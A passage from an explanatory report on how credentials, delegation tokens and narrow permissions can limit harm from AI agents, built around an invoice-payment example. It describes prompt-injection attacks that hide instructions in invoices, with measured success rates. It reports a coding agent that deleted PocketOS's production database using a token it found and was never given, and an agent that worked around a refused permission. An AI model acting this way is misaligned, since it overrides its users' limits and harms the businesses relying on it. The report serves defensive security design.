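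Zou and colleagues describe measurements of AgentKernel's overhead as pending and have published none. Sambrook and Sovio measured a different system that keeps keys out of the agent's reach. Each signing request took about 10 milliseconds with a software keystore and about 350 milliseconds with a TPM, a security chip found in many computers. The longer delay hardly matters for a weekly payment run, but the TPM performed poorly with many agents at once. In a separate load test, the average wait rose from 1.3 seconds with one agent to 31 seconds with twenty, and 67 of 100 requests failed, mostly because the chip was so slow that the agents' five-minute sessions expired.

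Protecting the key doesn't control what the agent signs. Sambrook and Sovio tested this with three language models that tend to follow injected instructions. With the key in a keystore but their other checks switched off, attackers got the agent to sign the wrong document in 18 of 108 attempts. The keystore did stop agents from leaking the key, which had happened in 8 of 36 attempts when the key was in an ordinary file.

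A simple check stopped the unwanted signatures. The operator recorded a hash of the approved document before the agent read any outside material, and the system refused to sign any other document. With all protections on, none of the 144 attacks succeeded, including the attempts to steal the key. An AI judge that compared each request with the user's instructions was much less reliable. When the attacker gave a substitute document a plausible name, such as one ending in "final_approved", the judge accepted it in all 60 trials.

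Sambrook and Sovio suggest using the same approach for payments by fixing the amount and recipient before an agent reads the invoice. In the payment run, the company could copy the approved amounts and account numbers from the ledger before anyone opened the PDFs. The white text could still mislead the paying agent, but the system would not sign a payment to the new account. This only works for payments the company can specify in advance. For anything else, Sambrook and Sovio's system asks a person to approve the request.

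### What attestation can't see

Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content", which is why an agent's credentials stay valid through a prompt injection. Frequent renewal doesn't help. SPIRE, which Vega describes as verifying programs continuously, checks properties such as the machine, the account and the package. If the certificate came up for renewal just after the agent had read the bad invoice, the renewal would succeed, because none of those properties would have changed.

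Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), the group behind AgentKernel, argue in *InterSAGE* that existing credentials cover too little. An ordinary TLS certificate ties a key to a domain name, while a SPIFFE document ties it to a running program. They propose an identity card that also covers the developer, the code package, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. The card would help a service decide whether to trust an unfamiliar agent, but it would also remain valid through a prompt injection.

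Attestation also works only if the operating system can tell the agent apart from other programs. On a laptop, the agent often runs under the clerk's user account, as do the browser and any script the agent writes, so a condition based on the account would match all of them. Checking the program's location on disk may not help much either, since many agents are scripts run by a general-purpose program such as Python, and other Python scripts would show the same location. Kalyanasundaram notes that an agent that operates the computer directly inherits access to whatever the user's session can reach.

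Hardware keys don't solve this problem by themselves. Sambrook and Sovio warn that if the clerk's ordinary tools can use the same key, an agent that can run commands could use those tools to get signatures without going through the checks. The agent should have its own key and run under a separate user account or, better, on a separate virtual machine.

### When the issuer is compromised

Anyone who controls the issuing service can forge the identities it covers. Vega describes several ways this could happen with SPIRE. An attacker who takes over the certificate authority compromises the entire trust domain. An attacker with access to the server's database could register their own program as the paying agent or add their own key to the list that other programs trust. Changing that list on a single service would deceive that service. AgentKernel has the same weakness, and Zou and colleagues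 say losing its central registry's signing key would be "catastrophic for the identity pillar".

If someone used a forged certificate, the paying agent's name would appear in the payment service's log even if no copy of that agent had been running that day. An investigator who trusted the signature would start by questioning the wrong people.

A compromised helper should do less damage, because the server sends it only the entries that its machine is allowed to use. An attacker could impersonate only the programs registered for that machine. To limit the damage from a compromised issuer, Vega recommends several small trust domains with separate certificate authorities instead of one large domain. If the accounts department had its own domain, an attacker who broke into the website team's issuer still couldn't forge the paying agent's identity.

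## How authority passes from a person to an agent and on to other agents

A certificate can prove that a request came from the paying agent, but the payment service also needs to check whether anyone authorised that agent to pay. In the payment run, the clerk gives some authority to the paying agent, which passes part of it to the reading agent. The credentials they use determine how much of this delegation history reaches the systems that receive their requests.

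### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two main ways an agent can act for a person. In impersonation, the agent receives a credential that identifies only the person, so services can't tell the two apart. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the credential identifies both the person and the agent acting for them.

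An agent that impersonates a person can be limited as tightly as one that acts under delegated authority. For example, its credential could allow it only to read invoices for ten minutes. But the log of an impersonated request contains only the person's name, whereas the log of a delegated request can also contain the agent's.

The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) describes people lending their credentials to agents as the most pressing threat to agent systems. It reports that private equity firms use AI assistants that log in as partners to research acquisitions, and that insurers use agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. These examples are accounts from members who specialize in identity, and they don't show how common the practice is.

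Some agents can hardly avoid impersonation. South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that an agent operating a web browser uses the same pages as a person, so a service has almost no way to tell them apart.

### How OAuth gives one program access

Delegation usually builds on OAuth, a framework for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. Suppose the clerk connects the paying agent to the payment service:

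1. The agent's software opens a sign-in page in the clerk's browser and lists the permissions it wants. The page belongs to an authorisation server, which issues tokens for the payment service.
2. The clerk signs in and approves the list. The agent never receives the password.
3. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the agent's software with a code that works once.
4. The software exchanges the code for an access token.
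5. The software attaches the token to its requests, and the payment service checks that the token is valid and covers each one.

A method called PKCE protects the authorization code. The software generates a random secret, sends a hash of it at the start, and sends the secret itself when it exchanges the code. Someone who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret.

Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles this single step from a person to a program well but does not support longer chains. If the paying agent gave its token to the reading agent, the reading agent could make payments too, and the payment service would attribute them to the paying agent.

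### Exchanging a token at the next hop

Token exchange lets each agent have its own token. A program sends the authorisation server a token it already has and requests a different one. The request must include a subject token, which identifies the person the work is for. It can also include an actor token, which identifies the party doing the work, and specify the service the program will call and the scope requested there.

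The actor token is optional, but Jones and colleagues note that delegation is impossible without it. A developer who leaves it out can still get a working token that identifies only the clerk, so the mistake looks easy to miss.

The authorisation server should also authenticate whoever makes the request. Otherwise, a thief could exchange one stolen token for tokens to other services. The clerk's token can contain a `may_act` field identifying who may act for the clerk, which the server can use to reject requests from other agents.

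For the second hop, the paying agent calls the reading agent with a token meant only for that call. The reading agent sends this token to the authorisation server as the subject token, adds its own identity token as the actor token, and asks for permission to read from the invoice store. The contents of the new token could be:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.company.example",
  "sub": "clerk@company.example",
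  "aud": "invoice-store",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "exp": 1796397000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/accounts/reading-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://company.example/accounts/paying-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

- `iss` is the issuer, the company's authorisation server. It signs the token, and the invoice store checks the signature.
- `sub` is the subject, the clerk for whom the agents are working.
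- `aud` is the audience, the only service that should accept the token. The payment service should reject it.
- `scope` allows the holder to read invoices and nothing else.
- `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. This one is 15:10 UTC on 4 December 2026.
- The outer `act` is the current actor, the reading agent.
- The inner `act` is the earlier actor, the paying agent. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest actor in the innermost one.

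The authorisation server writes all of the history in the token. The agents don't sign it, so the invoice store has to trust that the server recorded each step correctly.

In the standard, Jones and colleagues also require services to base access decisions on the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. If the company discovers that someone has taken over the paying agent, an invoice store that follows the standard can't reject the reading agent's token just because the inner field names the paying agent. The authorisation server would have to stop issuing tokens for that chain. Investigators can still use the inner field if the store logs it.

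A program that requests one token for several services asks for every scope it lists at every one of those services. If the paying agent requests "read" and "write" for both the ledger and the invoice store, its request includes permission to alter invoices. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this. Each token also has to be cancelled separately, because cancelling the original token does not automatically cancel tokens that agents have already obtained with it.

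### Adding limits without asking the issuer

Token exchange requires a call to the authorisation server at every hop. South notes that this keeps control in one place but adds delay. Token exchange also doesn't guarantee that permissions shrink with each hop, since the server's policy determines what each new token allows. The OpenID Foundation warns that agents can accumulate privileges if permissions don't shrink. For example, an agent that can impersonate both an email agent and a finance agent effectively has access to both systems.

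Attenuation means narrowing a credential before passing it on. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let the holder do this without contacting the issuer. They use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Someone without the key can't feasibly produce the right code for a new message or work out the key from the code.

The issuer computes the first signature from its secret key *K* and the token's identifier. Each added restriction, called a caveat, produces a new signature, with the previous signature serving as the key:

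*sig*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

*sig*ᵢ = HMAC(*sig*ᵢ₋₁, *caveat*ᵢ)

Suppose the invoice store issues a macaroon to the paying agent and keeps *K* to itself. To let the reading agent open only this week's folder, the paying agent adds the caveat "folder = week 49" and computes *sig*₁ from *sig*₀ and that text. It sends the reading agent the identifier, the caveat and *sig*₁, but keeps *sig*₀. The reading agent could add another caveat, such as an earlier expiry time, and compute *sig*₂.

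When the reading agent presents the macaroon, the store starts from *K* and recomputes the signatures in order. If the last one matches the signature on the macaroon, nobody has altered the identifier or the caveats. The store then checks that the request satisfies every caveat, so it would refuse to open a document from week 48.

If a hidden instruction makes the reading agent try to open last month's invoices, the agent can delete the folder caveat, but the token is then valid only with *sig*₀, which the agent never received. It can't calculate *sig*₀ from *sig*₁, because HMAC can't be reversed, or from the identifier without *K*. Rewriting the caveat fails for the same reason. Any holder can add a caveat, because that requires only the latest signature, which every holder has.

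The restriction binds only the agents further along the chain, because the paying agent still has *sig*₀ and can use the less restricted version itself. An ordinary macaroon is also a bearer token unless one of its caveats requires proof of possession.

Macaroons are weaker than token exchange as a record of who did what. A caveat shows a limit but not who added it, and a holder could write any name in a caveat. The store also needs *K* to check a macaroon, and anyone with *K* can create new ones, so the company would not want to share *K* with an outside firm. Biscuits, a newer format that also allows attenuation, avoid this key-sharing problem by using public-key signatures, which other services can check without being able to create tokens.

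Neither format protects against a first token that is too broad. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that selects permissions by how well their meaning matches the task and then issues macaroons that grant them. The cryptography prevents later agents from widening the permissions, but if the initial selection includes permission to edit bank details, the macaroon is valid for those edits.

### Carrying the details of a transaction

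The example token would let the reading agent open any invoice, but it doesn't record which payments the clerk wanted. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token that carries such details through a company's internal systems. When a request arrives from outside, the system that receives it exchanges the access token for a transaction token. Each internal system then uses the new token to decide whether to do its part.

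The token records a unique transaction number, the person or program it concerns, the internal program that requested it, a narrow purpose and an expiry time, normally no more than a few minutes away. It can also include details that must stay the same throughout the transaction. In the draft's example, the token for an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares lasts six minutes. The issuer signs these details, so a system that later receives the token can detect any change to the quantity.

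For the payment run, the fixed details could include the payee, the amount and the account number. As with Sambrook and Sovio's check on signatures, the company would have to fix these details before any agent opened a PDF. Otherwise, the token could protect the attacker's account number.

The base draft has no field for the chain of agents. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding one field for the agent that acts and another for the person or system that started it. Transaction tokens also work only inside the company, because systems elsewhere must not accept them.

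### Crossing into another organisation

The payment service belongs to another firm, which has its own authorisation server and no reason to accept tokens from the company's server. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the paying agent can get a token that the payment service will accept. The agent asks the company's authorisation server for a grant, a signed statement addressed to the payment firm's authorisation server. It presents the grant to that server and receives an access token for the payment service.

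The two firms have to set this up in advance. The payment firm's server needs the company's public keys and a policy that lets the company issue grants. It also needs a way to identify the clerk, because it must refuse a grant if it can't identify the person in it.

The company's server may add, remove or change details when it creates the grant, so information can be lost at the boundary. If the company leaves out the names of its internal agents for privacy, the payment firm's log could include the clerk but not the paying agent. An investigator would then need the company's own logs to identify that agent.

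*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) adapts this method for companies whose staff already sign in to outside services through one identity provider. The provider issues the grant, so the clerk doesn't have to approve the connection at each service. The company also gains oversight, since an ordinary OAuth connection between two applications isn't visible to its identity provider.

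Each grant works for one receiving server. If the payment firm's own agent then had to contact a bank, it would need another grant, from a provider the bank trusts, or some other method. The draft also lets a request include an actor token but doesn't define how to process it. Parecki and colleagues warn that a program could pair a clerk's valid token with an unrelated actor token and obtain a grant that overstates the actor's authority. They leave the rules for preventing this to future extensions, a serious omission for anyone who needs to know which agent acted.

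### How far the proposals have got

Internet drafts expire after six months unless somebody posts a new version, and many never become standards. The main documents had reached different stages by autumn 2026:

| Method | What it carries to the next system | Main gap for agents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The person, the current actor and, if the server records them, earlier actors | Services may not use earlier actors in access decisions | Published standard |
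| Transaction tokens | The person or program concerned, the requesting program, the purpose and fixed details | No field for the chain of agents, and no use outside one organisation | Draft 11, July 2026, with working-group agreement. The group planned to submit it for approval in December. |
| Identity chaining | The person, plus whatever the first server includes | Agents' names can disappear at the boundary | Approved and waiting for final editing |
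| Identity assertion grant | The person, the registered program, the receiving server and, optionally, the scope | No rules for identifying the acting agent | Draft 04, May 2026, with an expiry date of 22 November |

Identity chaining is the most mature of the three newer methods. The IETF's approval notice mentions many implementations, including version 26.5 of Keycloak, an open-source identity server. *Implementation Status of OAuth Identity Chaining and Transaction Tokens* (Agnihotri, 2026) reports an open-source implementation of both drafts and matches each of their binding sections to the code. This implementation is evidence that developers can build both, but it doesn't show how well they withstand attack.

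The OpenID Foundation describes a request that passes from a person through several agents to an outside service, which may see only the last agent. It argues that existing token formats don't represent this history cleanly. The nested `act` field can hold the names, so much of the problem seems to be that systems use it differently or not at all. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes common rules for the field. Under these rules, a token would separately identify the registered software, the person who gave permission and the actor using it. This draft and Raut's are individual proposals that expire on 1 November and 23 November 2026, respectively.

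Zhou and Zhang describe two more specialised credential schemes. The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to specific calls, so a payment token could be limited to one transfer instead of an afternoon of payments. Authenticated delegation, an earlier proposal by South and others, links the user, the agent and its permitted scope through existing identity protocols. It is closer to ordinary OAuth and would presumably be easier for companies to adopt.

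### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol's optional authorisation rules follow OAuth 2.1, an updated version of OAuth that requires PKCE. Zhou and Zhang's 2026 survey describes the protocol's scopes as coarse-grained, so a token might permit use of a payment tool without specifying a payee.

The bigger problem for tracing an action may be how the tool connects to the service behind it. As South explained in October 2025, the protocol's authorisation rules covered the connection between the agent's software and the tool server. The tool server then had to log in to the service by another, often custom, method. In the payment run, the paying agent could present a perfect delegation token to a payment tool, but the tool could then call the payment service with one key for the whole company, so the payment log would contain only the company's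 name.

South also criticises a feature that let any program register itself with a server and receive credentials. This made it easy to connect new tools, but it led to many registered programs with no link to a developer or company. Under one proposed replacement, each program publishes a description of itself at a web address, where the server can fetch and check it.

### One agent, several users

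An OAuth token normally represents the authority of one person. South gives the example of a chief financial officer who has an agent answer questions in a company chat channel. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, so it may reveal salaries to everyone in the channel. To be safe, the agent should use only the permissions that everyone in the channel shares, but South found no widely used protocol for this.

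The same problem would arise in the payment run if two clerks instructed one paying agent in a shared conversation. Suppose one clerk can approve large payments and the other can't. A token in the first clerk's name would let the agent carry out the second clerk's request for a large payment, and the request would be logged under the wrong name. Giving each clerk a separate agent instance would solve this, but the clerks would lose the shared conversation. Rules that check each person's attributes can also help, though South expects them to be complicated to build.

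### Proving that a person delegated the task

Published measurements of delegation methods are scarce. South, for example, mentions the delay from token exchange but gives no figure. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) tests whether a person's face can show who delegated a task.

Their system, BIND, takes a new image of the clerk's face when the clerk assigns the task and converts it into a string of bits, *b′*. It also encrypts the agent's identifier and scope and adds error-correcting bits, which produces a codeword *A*. It combines the two strings with XOR, an operation that flips each bit of *A* where *b′* has a 1:

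*S* = *b′* ⊕ *A*

The agent carries *S* in its delegation token. When it wants to act, an identity service combines *S* with the face data it already holds for the clerk, *b*:

*b* ⊕ *S* = *A* ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *b′*)

If both images show the clerk, *b* and *b′* differ in relatively few bits. The result is then *A* with a few errors, which the error-correcting code can repair. The service recovers the encrypted identifier and scope, and a second service decrypts them and issues the agent's working credentials. If the images show different people, the result has too many errors to repair.

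On a standard set of face images, the best version recognised 96% of genuine matches at a setting that allowed no false ones, so about one genuine attempt in 25 would fail. This measures only face matching, not how the system would perform against someone attacking a working agent.

BIND also fits poorly with agents that create helpers as they go. The clerk can approve the paying agent and the reading agent together if the plan includes both from the start, but any helper the paying agent adds later needs its own approval from the clerk. Benjamin and colleagues suggest requiring this extra approval only for critical tasks.

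### A valid chain for an unwanted payment

A delegation chain, like an agent's identity, stays valid through a prompt injection. If a clerk lets an agent make payments and an injected prompt makes it pay an attacker, the chain still proves that the clerk let the agent make payments, even though the clerk never wanted that one.

Otsuka and colleagues identify five critical gaps that current technology doesn't close, one of which is checking an agent's actions against what the user meant. Zhou and Zhang explain that part of the difficulty is letting documents influence an agent's decisions without letting them grant new permissions. An invoice, for example, legitimately supplies the amount and the due date, but it shouldn't be able to authorize a different payee. An ordinary access token can't enforce this distinction because it contains no information about which text led the agent to make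 a request.

The company could ask the clerk to confirm each payment. An OpenID standard called CIBA supports this by sending the request to the clerk's phone while the agent continues with other work. The message can include the payee and account number, so the clerk may notice the change. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that such requests can keep up with autonomous agents. South describes an advertising agent that makes hundreds of changes in seconds, and expects people who face that many prompts to approve them without reading. Confirmation suits a weekly payment run much better, especially if the system asks only about accounts that have changed.

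Google's Agent Payments Protocol is designed to record what the user wanted as evidence. As South describes it, the user's general instruction becomes a signed "intent mandate", and the user's approval of a specific purchase becomes a signed "cart mandate". For tasks the user has authorised in advance, the agent can create the cart mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the intent mandate. The protection then depends on those conditions. If the clerk's intent mandate lists the approved account numbers, the attacker's account fails the check, but if it only authorises payment of this week's approved invoices, the agent could create a valid cart mandate for the fraudulent transfer.

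## How narrow permissions limit damage

Narrow permissions, such as a mandate that lists the approved account numbers, limit the damage an agent's mistakes can do, though they don't make the agent more reliable.

### What a credential can damage

It helps to think of a credential as a set *G* of permitted pairs, each made up of an operation and a resource:

*G* = {(read, invoice 2071), (pay, supplier 12), …}

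The credential's blast radius is everything its holder could harm by using those pairs, in any order and as often as the systems allow. It doesn't depend on the holder's intentions, so it is the same for a prompt injection, a model's mistake and a stolen key.

Suppose the ledger lists 300 suppliers, the company's payment account holds £500,000, and the clerk wants to pay 12 approved invoices from 12 suppliers, totalling £38,400. The paying agent could have either a broad key to all three systems or a grant limited to those invoices, those suppliers' known accounts and that total.

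| | Broad key | Narrow grant |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices the agent can open | All of them | 12 |
| Suppliers whose bank details it can change | 300 | None |
| Accounts it can pay | Any | 12 |
| Most it can pay out | £500,000 | £38,400 |
| Most that a stranger can receive | £500,000 | Nothing |

The white text in the invoice contains instructions to change the bank details and pay a new account, and the narrow grant permits neither. A smaller risk remains, because one of the 12 suppliers could hide an instruction to pay that supplier the whole £38,400. Fixing the amount for each invoice and allowing only one payment per invoice would prevent this.

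The spending cap applies to the total of many payments, so some system has to track that total. Zhou and Zhang describe two purchasing agents that each have permission to buy one item, for a task that needs only one. Each agent stays within its limit, but together they buy two. As a solution, they describe a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the limit before buying. Each reservation happens in a single step, so two agents can't reserve the same part. If a request times out, the amount should stay reserved until someone confirms whether the purchase went through.

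Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives a more formal definition for chains of agents. The company scores each resource *r* from 0 to 1 for the harm its misuse could do, and sets a total budget for the session. If *R* is the set of resources an agent may use, its blast radius is

*BR* = {*r* in *R* : score(*r*) ≤ budget − amount already used}

With a budget of 1, an agent that has used 0.7 can no longer access a resource that scores 0.5. Each agent in the chain receives at most the previous agent's resources and inherits the amount already used, so Muruaga can prove that delegation never increases the blast radius. The proof doesn't help if the company chose bad scores, because agents could still access a database whose score was too low.

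### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, where PocketOS tests changes. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

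To do this, the agent searched for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request, and Railway's API carried it out without requiring confirmation. The volume held production data, and its backups appeared to be deleted too. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

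On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS whether it could recover the rest of the data.

The deletion also made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway eventually recovered everything, according to its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not the customer has set up backups.

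Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it permits everything, and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, as well as OAuth permissions for outside applications. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious. Railway seems to be right that narrower tokens existed, but Abdelwahab describes workspace and project tokens as limiting where the holder can act rather than what it can do. Crane may therefore still be right that PocketOS couldn't have made an ordinary token just for domain changes.

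According to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, the company then changed its API so that volume deletions wait 48 hours and customers can undo them, as the dashboard already allowed. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make each token's access level clearer.

| Safeguard | What would have happened to the delete request | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| A token limited to domain changes | Railway refuses it | The agent could still have broken the domains |
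| A token limited to staging | Railway refuses it, provided it checks which environment the volume belongs to | The agent could still have damaged staging |
| A 48-hour delay | Railway accepts it, and PocketOS can undo it | An outage until somebody noticed |
| Backups stored elsewhere | Railway deletes the volume | An outage during recovery, and the loss of anything newer than the last copy |

A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, while the other two safeguards would only have made it easier to reverse. But those two still help when a task requires permission to delete things. Neither can make a document private again after a stranger has read it, or recover a payment that has left the company. For payments, the nearest equivalent might be to hold any transfer to a new account for a day or two.

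PocketOS's agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the task. Its real blast radius therefore covered every credential it could find. If an agent can read credentials with permissions *G*₁ to *G*ₙ, it has

*G*₁ ∪ *G*₂ ∪ … ∪ *G*ₙ

Even a token limited to the staging task would not have helped while the agent could open a file containing the account-wide token. Cursor's instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, so the deletion shows that an instruction in a prompt does not remove a permission. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but this is weak evidence of the cause because a model composes such an explanation after the event.

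### Writing permissions down in advance

The simplest way to choose permissions is to use a fixed role. An administrator decides once what an agent that makes payments may do, and every instance receives the same permissions. Because the role has to cover the most demanding task, most instances get more permissions than they need. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) instead proposes converting the user's plain-language instructions into structured permissions that people can review and software can enforce.

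A role often determines only which tools an agent has. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege should also cover whether the current step needs the tool, what values the agent passes to it, how much data the model gets back and what authority a helper agent receives. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three popular toolkits, LangChain, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, they restrict which tools an agent can call but don't authorise each call based on its actual values, so an agent with a payment tool could pay anyone.

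Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, let a program ask for permission with specific values attached. A request for one of the 12 invoices could include:

```json
{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "invoice": "2071",
  "payee_account": "supplier 12, account ending 4410",
  "amount": { "currency": "GBP", "value": "3200.00" }
}
```

The payment service has to define this format and compare every field with the payment it receives. Otherwise the details can get lost. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records this limit correctly, but the system then issues a token with a general permission to send mail. Even though the mail service checks the token properly, it would let the agent write to anyone.

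*Beyond OAuth* (2026) makes the more basic objection that a scope covers a kind of action, such as sending money, while a task implies one particular action, whose details may come from another service. For example, an agent may receive its payment token before it learns the right account number from the ledger. The paper's system, PAuth, works out the permitted calls from the task description. In the paper's tests on a separate OpenClaw agent and on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with hostile instructions hidden in the data, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that task descriptions can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt could contain requests that go beyond what the user intended.

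### Rules on each tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, combine rules written by a language model with checks by ordinary software:

1. A model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what values.
2. Before each call, the software compares it with the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. After each tool result, the model can propose new rules.
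4. A logic solver works out whether the new rules would permit anything that the old ones didn't. If not, they take effect at once. If so, somebody has to approve them.

In the payment run, the first rules could allow payments in general. Once the paying agent had read the list of approved invoices, the model could narrow them to the 12 accounts. No rule would allow changes to bank details. If the white text led the model to propose a rule that allowed them, the solver would identify it as an expansion.

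Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, but only 1.0% did once Progent was checking its calls. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

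In these tests the approver accepted every expansion, to simulate a careless user. The solver can't protect someone who approves everything, so the results mainly show that GPT-4o wrote good rules. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer had little to check. The AgentDojo setup also let agents use non-sensitive, read-only tools freely. Shi and colleagues did not measure how many unnecessary permissions the rules left.

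*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write such rules, and that hostile text may lead the model to loosen them. The solver protects against loosened rules only if the approver rejects the change. The paper also notes that Progent does not cover attacks that affect only what an agent writes. If the reading agent gave the clerk a false summary of an invoice, Progent would have no tool call to block.

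### The smallest set that covers a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the scopes that services already offer. The agent submits a plan that lists the calls it intends to make, and MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that permits them all:

minimise Σ cost(*s*) · *x*ₛ

so that, for every call in the plan, *x*ₛ = 1 for at least one scope *s* that permits it.

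Here *x*ₛ is 1 if MiniScope selects scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't, and the cost of a scope is the number of API methods it permits. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a worse result, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods each have several scopes that can authorise them. MiniScope prompts the user to approve any scopes the agent doesn't yet have, withholds the real credentials from the agent and blocks calls outside the approved set.

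For the evaluation, a language model wrote requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. Zhu and colleagues then had five models choose scopes for the same plans. On average, the models' choices permitted 1.03 to 2.19 times as many methods as MiniScope's. GPT-5 did best. The largest excess was Qwen3-30B's, on tasks that involved several services. Some choices were also too narrow to complete the plan. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time.

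The same technique revealed excess permissions in products in use in late 2025. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 methods, but its tools needed only 32. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete emails, though its interface advertised only reading. ChatGPT's Notion connector requested 32 methods and needed 13. Claude's Gmail connector requested exactly the methods it needed.

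Zhu and colleagues didn't test how many attacks MiniScope stops, so the evidence covers excess permissions but not harm. The penalty assigned to each scope is also a crude measure, because a scope with ten harmless lookups gets a higher penalty than a scope with one deletion. Developers can substitute another measure.

There may also be no single smallest set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines Google's catalogue of 517 APIs. A method there can list several scopes, any one of which is enough, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. Suppose one permission covers all of a supplier's invoices and another covers all of this week's invoices. Either would let the reading agent open the document it needs, but neither is contained in the other, so somebody has to decide which unneeded access matters less.

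The result also depends on the plan. Zhou and Zhang compare a plan that prepares a report by processing approved records locally with one that sends a larger dataset to an outside service. The second plan may need every permission it requests, even though the first would do the job with fewer. They suggest that an agent first look for an adequate plan within the permissions it already has. Similarly, if the white text adds a change of bank details to the paying agent's plan, MiniScope will find the smallest permission for that change, and the clerk will have to refuse it.

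### Matching permissions by meaning

Zhou and Zhang describe a system by El Helou and colleagues that, like CAPMAS, matches scopes to the meaning of the task. It needs no plan, so it can issue a token before the agent reads anything hostile. However, a permission can be worded like the task without being needed for it. For example, the task "pay approved supplier invoices" sounds a lot like the permission "update supplier payment details", which an agent paying invoices should not have.

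Models also tend to choose broader permissions than a task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to set up read-only billing access but chose a role with full administrative control. An automatic check caught the mismatch.

Training may improve these choices. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains a main agent to give each helper only the tools and folders its part of the task requires. In a case study about a disputed land boundary, the helpers analysed satellite images, survey data and legal documents. The trained model gave them much narrower access than the original model did, and they still completed the task.

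*SkillScope* (2026) looks for excess permissions in skills, which are shared packages of instructions and code for agents. It examined 68,312 real skills and found that 6,590, or about 10%, included actions the user's task didn't need. Adding restrictions to these skills reduced the number of excess actions by 88.56%, and agents could still complete legitimate tasks.

### When the agent needs something new

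An agent often discovers what access it needs only after it has started. One of the 12 invoices might refer to a credit note in a folder that the grant doesn't cover. The agent may pay too much if the company refuses all new permissions, but if the company grants them automatically, an attacker can get them too.

Zhou and Zhang suggest first giving the agent limited permission to explore, then asking for approval of any further permissions once it has a plan. The agent can learn from the invoice that the credit note exists, but it can open the note only if the clerk or an existing rule allows it.

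A permitted call can also return something not listed in the original grant, such as a new account or shared folder. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) adds a separate check before the agent can use that resource.

Refusing a permission request may not stop an agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests and the agent carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit. PocketOS's agent also worked around an obstacle, so a company that refuses a permission needs to block the other routes to the same result.

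### People who approve everything

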